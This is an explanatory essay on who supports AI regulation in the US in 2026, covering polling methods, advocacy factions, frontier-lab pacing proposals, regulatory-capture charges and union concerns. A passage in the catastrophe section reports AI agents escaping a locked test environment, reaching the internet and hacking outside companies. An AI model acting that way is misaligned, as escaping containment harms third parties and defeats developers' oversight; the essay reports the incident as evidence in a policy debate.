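# Who supports AI regulation and why: public opinion, interest groups and the durability of policy

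## What the polls show and who the organized supporters are

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation means binding public rules on building or using AI. A legislature can require safety tests before a company releases a new system, make the company liable for harm its product causes, or limit particular uses. Voluntary promises by companies do not count, since companies can drop them.

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulation. Most of the polling on the subject is American, and so are most of the contested votes. The organized supporters include researchers who fear for human survival, teachers' unions, Republican populists and at least one large AI company, and they often agree on little beyond the need for rules.

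### What "regulation" means in a poll question

Pollsters ask about AI regulation at very different levels of detail. Some ask only whether there should be more or less of it, and the headline figure in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a question of this kind. A person who answers "more" may be thinking of labels on AI-made pictures or of a ban on the most powerful systems, and the pollster cannot tell which. "Guardrails" is an even vaguer term, and few people are likely to oppose them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91% of adults called it very or somewhat important that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems.

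Quinnipiac also asked a more specific question, whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. 86% said yes and 9% said no. The question specifies a duty, who would bear it and a cost, but not who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them. Questions about a single named measure, such as a new agency or a guaranteed off switch, are more specific still.

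Poll questions about specific measures use legal terms that many respondents will not know, such as preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Someone who likes the idea of one national standard may not realize that it could cancel a stricter rule in their own state. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, tested a list of proposals on voters in June 2026, and preempting state AI laws did worst (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

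A moratorium is a temporary ban, and whom it restrains depends on what it bans. A moratorium on AI development restrains the industry, as does one on the construction of data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models, while a moratorium on state AI laws restrains regulators. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors opposed it, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

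### Who answers, and who pays

A poll's results depend as much on how the pollster finds people as on what the pollster asks them. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, because the pollster draws at random from a nearly complete list, such as telephone numbers, postal addresses or the roll of registered voters. Gallup, for instance, recruits its standing panel by dialing random numbers or picking random addresses. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, whom the pollster selects or weights so that their age, sex, race and other traits match the population's.

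Probability samples need weighting too, since many of the people selected never answer. AP-NORC adjusts for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote, according to its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). Random selection, however, gives the margin of error a meaning. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin on a percentage near 50 is about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. Weighting increases the variance of the estimate by a factor called the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability panel in June and July 2026, with a design effect of 1.67. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying this by the square root of 1.67 gives about 3.5 points, the margin reported in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

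The formula for the margin of error assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply to a poll of volunteers, however many take part. The margin of error also doesn't account for the effect of question wording, whatever the kind of sample.

Who commissioned a poll also matters. A university or news organization usually has little to gain from one answer over another, but an advocate has a case to make and decides which questions to ask and which answers to publicize. The progressive group Demand Progress paid for a survey of 2,000 adults in September 2025. The published results, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), begin with a question on whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or by blackmailing users. The next question is whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If people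 answered the questions in that order, they had just been asked about nuclear weapons when they reached the one on safety. The survey's stated margin of error, 2.19 points, is exactly what the simple formula gives for a random sample of 2,000, with nothing added for weighting.

Advocates with quite different aims also report large majorities. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organization, reported that 92% of Americans think it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. Only 60% called it very or extremely important, while about a third called it somewhat important. An advocate's figures can still be accurate, but they are best read alongside an independent poll on the same point, if there is one.

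Navigator is hard to place on either side of that line. Navigator Research's *Our Mission* describes message guides for strategists, advocates and elected officials, and an earlier self-description offered "winning progressive messages". Its national surveys each reach about 1,000 registered voters, recruited from an opt-in panel and checked against a voter file, according to *Our Methodology*. So one of the most convenient numbers in the debate comes from volunteers surveyed by a project with a political purpose. The number still holds up well against the Annenberg figures below.

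### The main results of 2026

In Navigator's survey of October 1 to 5, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users and 57% of those who said they love the technology. Wanting more regulation therefore does not necessarily mean disliking AI. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably.

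In June and July, Annenberg's pollsters asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% said too little and 8% too much. A probability sample and an opt-in panel thus gave similar results despite asking different questions, so the estimate of roughly two in three looks reliable.

The rise is less certain. For two random samples of 1,000, a change has to exceed about four points, and more after weighting, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Navigator's six-point rise exceeds that threshold, but not by much, and the calculation is only a rough guide for a sample of volunteers. When Annenberg asked its question earlier, in February and March, 65% said too little. That share rose 2.5 points by the summer, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 7.2. Opinion may well have moved toward regulation during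 2026, but these two surveys do not prove it.

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel between September 24 and 28. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The "too quickly" share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In February, the Pew Research Center had found nearly the same overall share, 63% (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure and 19% chose "about the right pace", compared with about a quarter in the AP-NORC poll. Some of the people who seem content with the pace may have no view.

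People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting any law. The AP-NORC question about what the US government should prioritize is closer to policy. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

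A third poll, conducted by The Harris Poll and HarrisX for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, found that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, as MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on October 2. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% chose a new federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, 21% chose the AI companies and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Legislators who quote the 74% should also know about the 33%, because people can approve of an agency when a pollster offers them one and still rank it behind something else.

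### How the figure moves with the question

A Democratic and a Republican polling firm surveyed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News (2026) between May 15 and 18, drawing them at random from a national voter file. Of these voters, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked what regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation, but the question strongly favors the first answer because few people will say they oppose the public interest. In the same poll, 51% said the federal government should have "a great deal" of responsibility, and 54% said the tech industry should. So a good part of the 77% also expects tech companies to take much of the responsibility.

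A Vanderbilt University poll got lower numbers than the Fox News poll. It surveyed 1,032 adults between February 20 and 23, and 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. Several differences between the polls may explain the gap. They were taken three months apart, Fox News surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, and Vanderbilt asked whether people favored regulation while Fox News asked about urgency.

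Two polls taken in the same weeks allow a cleaner comparison. Vanderbilt found Republicans five points ahead of Democrats, while in Annenberg's spring survey 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a 24-point gap in the other direction. My best guess is that party loyalty affects the answers to Annenberg's question because it is partly about President Trump's government.

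The age pattern also varies between polls. In the Fox News poll, voters 65 and over were more likely to call regulation urgent (84%) than those under 30 (69%). In the AP-NORC poll, which asked about speed, younger people were more worried. In Annenberg's poll, 74% of those under 30 and 70% of those 65 and over said the government had done too little, but the younger group included only 213 people, so the four-point difference is not meaningful.

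Support for regulation drops furthest when the pollster mentions a serious drawback. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict rules, and 23% were not sure. Regulation still led by ten points, compared with 61 points on the Fox News question about the public interest.

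### The organized groups

Polls cover individuals, not the organizations that draft bills, pay for advertisements and attend hearings. Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, divides these organizations into six factions in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide she updated three days after the November 2026 midterm elections. She calls them the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists.

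The Tech Right is the main opponent of state regulation. It holds that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and that a single federal law should preempt state laws. It works mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million.

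The AI Safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the companies building the most capable models need binding rules now. It works with both parties. Much of its money comes from one of those companies, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action.

The AI Populists worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. They want to make it politically damaging to take the industry's money, and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. One of their groups, Guardrails Alliance, draws on two unions of teachers and professors and on employees of the AI industry.

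Gage gives the remaining three a smaller part in the elections because none of them spent PAC money. AI Ethics has influence but spends nothing on politics. The MAGA Populists appeared mainly as voters who turned against data centers and as Republican candidates whom both the safety and industry PACs courted. The Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

This is one way to divide the field. The news outlet Transformer, whose campaign finance tracker is the source of Gage's spending figures, uses two categories, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage objects that these labels hide the factions, and she has a point, because "pro-safety" includes both a network that Anthropic finances and groups that want AI money out of politics. Her own map follows organizations and money, so it is clearest where there were campaign donations to trace. None of her six faction names refers to workers or children,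 although people often mention both when they explain why they want rules.

### Four motives behind one answer

Grouping supporters by motive divides them differently. Some want rules because they believe AI could kill enormous numbers of people or escape human control, and that nobody could undo the damage. Some expect employers to use AI to replace them or lower their pay, and want legal protection before that happens. Others point to harm that AI products do now, above all to children, but also to people who lose their privacy or fall for scams. Others dislike the technology itself or the companies that own it, and do not want either to gain more power over their lives or more land in their town.

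The headline percentages cannot separate these people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, named job loss as his first concern and pictured driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", as Fortune quoted him. He is counted only once in any percentage, even though he raised both concerns. He is probably not unusual. If about eight in ten adults give high priority to protecting workers and about eight in ten to human control, then at least roughly six in ten give high priority to both.

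Even when polls ask people directly for their main worry, the answers can be too broad to show what it is. When Navigator Research had respondents pick their top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% society. But the safety option covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so people worried about scams would have chosen the same option as people worried about extinction. Opposition to data centers also reflects a mix of concerns. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% opposed one in their own community, and their reasons included natural resources, land use, utility bills and distrust of AI and the industry.

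The mix of motives matters because different motives can call for different laws. Mandatory safety tests for the few most capable models address the fear of catastrophe but would not protect Theusch's job. A limit on driverless trucks might save that job but would not affect those models. Age checks on chatbots protect children but address neither of those concerns. A county that refuses a data center avoids the noise and the demand on its water, but the company builds elsewhere and trains the same model there. Supporters of any of these four laws could cite the 66% who told Navigator they wanted more regulation, but that figure doesn't show how many of them would back any particular law.

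## Regulation to prevent catastrophe, and the companies that ask for it

People who want regulation because of catastrophic risk (mass death, or the loss of human control over AI) include prominent AI researchers, street protesters and the heads of several companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies' support brings money and access to Congress. It also gives critics a reason to suspect that the rules would mainly protect the companies.

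### The argument

At a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said AI "threatens everybody's life". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid the foundations of modern AI, have similar concerns, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

Their fear starts with how developers make AI. They train a model instead of writing its behavior line by line, and then test what it does. Training partly rewards success at tasks, so a model can learn to pursue success in ways nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that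 the agents did little damage because their abilities were limited. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar habits could take over computers across the whole internet. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue goals their developers did not choose, but how much the danger grows with capability is Amodei's own estimate.

People could also use AI to build weapons. In a July announcement of a political donation, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company first gave the model to a limited group of defenders to fix the flaws. No federal law required this, and another company could have sold access to anyone. The worry is greater in biology because software companies can patch a flaw, but nobody can recall a virus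 that has begun to spread.

Most safety law follows accidents. Cars crash, investigators find out why, and regulators or juries make the next car safer. This works because the society that suffers the accident survives to learn from it. If an AI system escaped human control for good, people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Liability also fails, because a lawsuit can take no more than the company has. A company worth $500 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $50 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one. People who reason this way don't have to believe catastrophe is likely, because even a chance of a few percent would justify a lot of caution if the loss were permanent.

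The companies want a law rather than a promise because they compete with each other. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down for safety or race ahead. Each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it wins the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, each company gains a point by racing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies. A law that took 2 points from any company that raced would make slowing down the better choice, because racing would then bring 2 instead of 3 if the rival slowed down, and −1 instead of 0 if the rival raced.

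The example doesn't fully explain why worried people keep building AI, because a company that expected the race to kill everyone would not count winning it as 4 points. Amodei argues that if Anthropic stayed out, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first. His argument works only if Anthropic is right that it would be more careful than whoever took its place.

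### Standards or a halt

If this argument is right, publishing test results is not enough, because a company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. People who accept it therefore usually want mandatory tests by someone other than the developer, and a government power to block models that fail. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Others think tests cannot make the technology safe in time and want development to stop.

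The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, is close to the second position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Under such a ban, companies would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, but they could go on making less powerful AI.

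On March 21, 2026, about 200 people joined the "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco. Understanding AI called it the largest AI safety protest in US history; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The protesters asked the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if every other company did the same. This addresses the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that makes the commitment gives up nothing unless all its rivals stop too.

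Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, chose the demand because he thought company leaders and employees could support it. He had tried something similar in September 2025, when he and another protester spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, and Hassabis replied, "I think so". Such a promise does not require a company to pause as long as one competitor refuses. The campaign also did not specify what would count as a pause or who would check it. Understanding AI's reporter thought this vagueness helped hold the coalition together, while Transformer's reporter doubted that such a hedged demand could draw large crowds.

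Employees of the companies took a more cautious position in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask it to slow development yet. OpenAI's response put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

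The letter is still unusual evidence because its signers know the technology well and most have a financial interest in its growth, so they had something to lose by signing. But Amodei and other senior executives also signed, which made signing much less risky for their staff.

Six weeks later, on September 12, the executives went further. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Leicht (2026), who writes on AI policy, explains the appeal of the word "pacing" in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. A pause means stopping and later resuming, perhaps in a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed based on how well security and institutions are keeping up. Leicht added that nobody yet knew what pacing would mean in practice.

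### Amodei's November proposals

When people first proposed a slowdown in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he believed that current models were worth studying and that time was short. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. He wrote that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make their models safer.

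Amodei proposed legislation on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments by the companies, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) quotes much of the detail. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. The embedded evaluators would have roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's release or its use inside the company, after a defined administrative process.

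The speed limit is the newest of these ideas. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Two groups of critics have estimated how much the wait would slow AI development. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are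 short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Both results depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. Unless the agency used its power to extend the wait, a delay of a few months would be well short of the year or two that Amodei thought would help.

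Amodei still rejects a halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small and that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees on both points. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, while Amodei proposes slowing to about 85.

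Supporters of standards and supporters of a halt can back the same bill for a while. Lifland backs Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and thinks the government should be able to block models. The two camps would later disagree about whether building should resume once a model passes its tests, as supporters of standards want, because supporters of a halt don't trust the tests.

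### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or the regulator that should restrain it. Since October 2025, David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Sacks is a technology investor who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump. He repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column.

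Sacks explained more of his reasoning in September, after the companies endorsed a slower pace. He wrote that the frontier companies could simply slow down, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

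A joint slowdown for safety could resemble a cartel in its form and some of its effects. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices and protect the companies that make them. A slowdown would spare each company some of the expense of racing the others, and it might preserve their current ranking. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

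Writers on both the right and the left share this suspicion, including some who support regulation. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues in a conservative magazine that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A person can therefore accept the charge of regulatory capture and still want stricter rules, as long as the companies don't write them.

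In his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial supporters of a rule can help each other. His example was a law that closes liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think selling alcohol that day is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public. The bootleggers profit from the law, so they have both the money and the motive to keep it in place. The two groups don't need to meet or even know of each other for this to work.

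The model also helps predict what a law will look like. Baptists care about the principle and may pay little attention to the drafting, while bootleggers care a great deal about it. They want a ban on legal sales, but not a serious effort to catch people who drink on Sundays. Similarly, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power plants had to install equipment to remove sulfur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal wanted to keep customers from switching to cleaner western coal.

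Everyone in Yandle's model can be telling the truth, and the Baptists can be right even when bootleggers benefit. If Sunday drinking did great harm, it would do so no matter who profited from the ban on Sunday sales.

Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action partly fits the "bootleggers and Baptists" model. The protesters and worried researchers are the Baptists, and Anthropic is the candidate for bootlegger because it sells frontier models and helps pay for the campaign. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so the first gift was at most a quarter of the total by then.

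Anthropic could profit from the rules in several ways. It already publishes safety frameworks and risk reports, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. It also supports tighter export controls on AI chips and action against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures might reduce the danger from misuse, but they would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic.

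People who think regulation favors large companies usually point to the cost of compliance. Suppose that following a safety law costs $10 million a year, whatever a company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million, enough to drive the smaller company out of the market. Exempting smaller companies changes this result. Lawfare describes provisions that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same $10 million would be 2% or less. Startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden, possibly because investors factor in the cost of growing past the threshold.

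Anthropic relies on this point in its defense. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that good regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. The company also differs from Yandle's bootleggers in other ways. A Sunday closing law puts no new restrictions on bootleggers, whereas a frontier AI law would apply to Anthropic first. Bootleggers also do better if nobody notices them, but Anthropic announced its gifts on its own website.

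The company adds that Public First Action may use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence any candidate's election. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, because Public First Action has several associated PACs, and money that pays for education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

Amodei's November essay answers Sacks's complaint about liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei answers the suggestion that the companies simply stop by citing the prisoner's dilemma. Sacks has a fair response, since four companies that have publicly endorsed a slower pace could each do more alone than they have so far.

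### Telling sincere support from self-interest

Sincere and self-interested companies can say the same things in public, so their statements don't show which companies are sincere. Their choices when safety conflicts with profit are better evidence.

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

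*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes further limits in the draft. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court for an order, and the court would have owed no deference to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

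The company defended the draft as a version of the framework it had published in June, but the two differed at least on evaluators. The Decoder reported that the June framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could shop for a lenient one. Under the October draft, evaluators could certify themselves.

Anthropic's draft supports a different charge of self-interest from the one Sacks makes. He expects the big companies to seek strong rules that keep competitors out, but the draft's rules were weak and would have protected every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals, from the government. Hashim attributes this to the Trump administration's hostile treatment of the company. That is a reasonable motive for wanting courts to check the government's power, but the draft still puts protecting the company from the government ahead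 of protecting the public from AI.

Anthropic changed its position after the leak. Its head of federal affairs called the language on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote in an essay that federal law should primarily set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. This shows that criticism from safety advocates can change the company's position, and that the position needed to change. The next bill Anthropic gives lawmakers will be better evidence of where it stands than the essay.

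Another test is whether a company makes sacrifices unilaterally. No law required the 14-day wait or the six-week training delay, and a company that cared only about profit would have little reason to accept them. But both sacrifices are small. Lifland estimates that the training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors therefore do not seem to have expected the plan to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

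Anthropic's support for regulation would be more credible if the company kept to a 60-day wait while its rivals refused, or backed a bill that gave regulators a strong power to block models and gave the company no relief from state law. If it instead pressed hard for export controls while letting the testing rules lapse, the bootlegger explanation, that it supports regulation for commercial gain, would be more plausible.

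The same comparison applies to OpenAI. Its leaders have called for companies to prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems, while its president, Greg Brockman, has helped finance the super PAC network that opposes state regulation. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donations don't establish the company's position, but they do give legislators reason to ask about it.

Motives can also change under pressure. Many founders of the leading AI companies were worried about AI from the start. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, as saying that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong. The founders' worry may have been real and may still be, but their companies now have investors and revenue to protect, and people who sincerely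 fear AI can still be wrong about how to regulate it.

### What the public makes of the companies' proposals

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, about a week after Amodei's call for mandatory testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported a federal power to block a system "found to pose a risk". The blocking question left out who decides that a system poses a risk and on what evidence, which is the hardest part. When the pollsters asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, only 49% chose the government, while 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

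Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Of the adults surveyed, 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% to do both equally. The other 33% said they didn't know enough to judge.

If 89% of adults support independent review and 43% think the industry's proposals mainly serve the industry, then at least 32% hold both views. Most people who distrust the companies' proposals, at least about three-quarters of them, evidently do not see the companies' self-interest as a reason to leave powerful AI untested.

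## Regulation to protect workers

Unions mainly want rules for employers that use AI on their workers, whoever built the model. A company can buy a model that has passed every independent safety test and still use it to score a call center worker's tone of voice.

### The case for giving workers a say

Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, told Understanding AI that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance more than as a new technology. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether AI ever matches human intelligence. Employers have always bought machines that replace workers or make their skills less valuable, and AI now lets them do the same to office staff.

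Software can lower workers' pay without putting them out of work. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and software can do the same job for $22. Her employer can replace her or offer her $22. She may well accept, because every other employer in her trade can buy the same software. She then keeps her job but loses more than a quarter of her pay. A union can bargain over how the employer introduces the software and who gets the savings. About nine in ten American workers have no union, and only a law could give them similar protection.

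Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, told a union convention in June 2026 that the billionaires promoting AI have "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). De-skilling means splitting a skilled job into simpler tasks so that employers can hire people at lower wages to do them.

AI also makes it easier to watch workers. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, describes systems that alert managers when employees talk in a bathroom or say the word "union" (AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*, 2025). The federation gives no figures for how common this is. Workers need to talk privately to start a union, so where this monitoring happens, it weakens their main means of objecting to everything else.

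The AFL-CIO cites the history of trade to answer the usual objection, that new technology makes a country richer and giving unions a say over it would delay the benefits for everyone. Its *Resolution 7* (2026) blames decades of bad trade and economic policy for the closure of more than 90,000 factories and the loss of 5 million manufacturing livelihoods. Economists disagree about how many of those jobs trade destroyed, since automation cut factory work too. But the federation's argument holds as long as a policy can enrich the country while ruining particular people, and compensation is unreliable. Congress did create a program to retrain and support workers who lost their jobs to trade, but the federation says political sabotage of the program has since deprived nearly 200,000 workers of help. People who remember this have reason to want a say before the technology arrives rather than rely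 on promised help afterwards.

### What the writers and actors won in 2023

Contract clauses show what workers ask for when they can bargain over AI directly, though unlike regulation they bind only the employers who sign them. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike over AI and pay, including payments for streaming. The writers stayed out for 148 days and the actors for 118.

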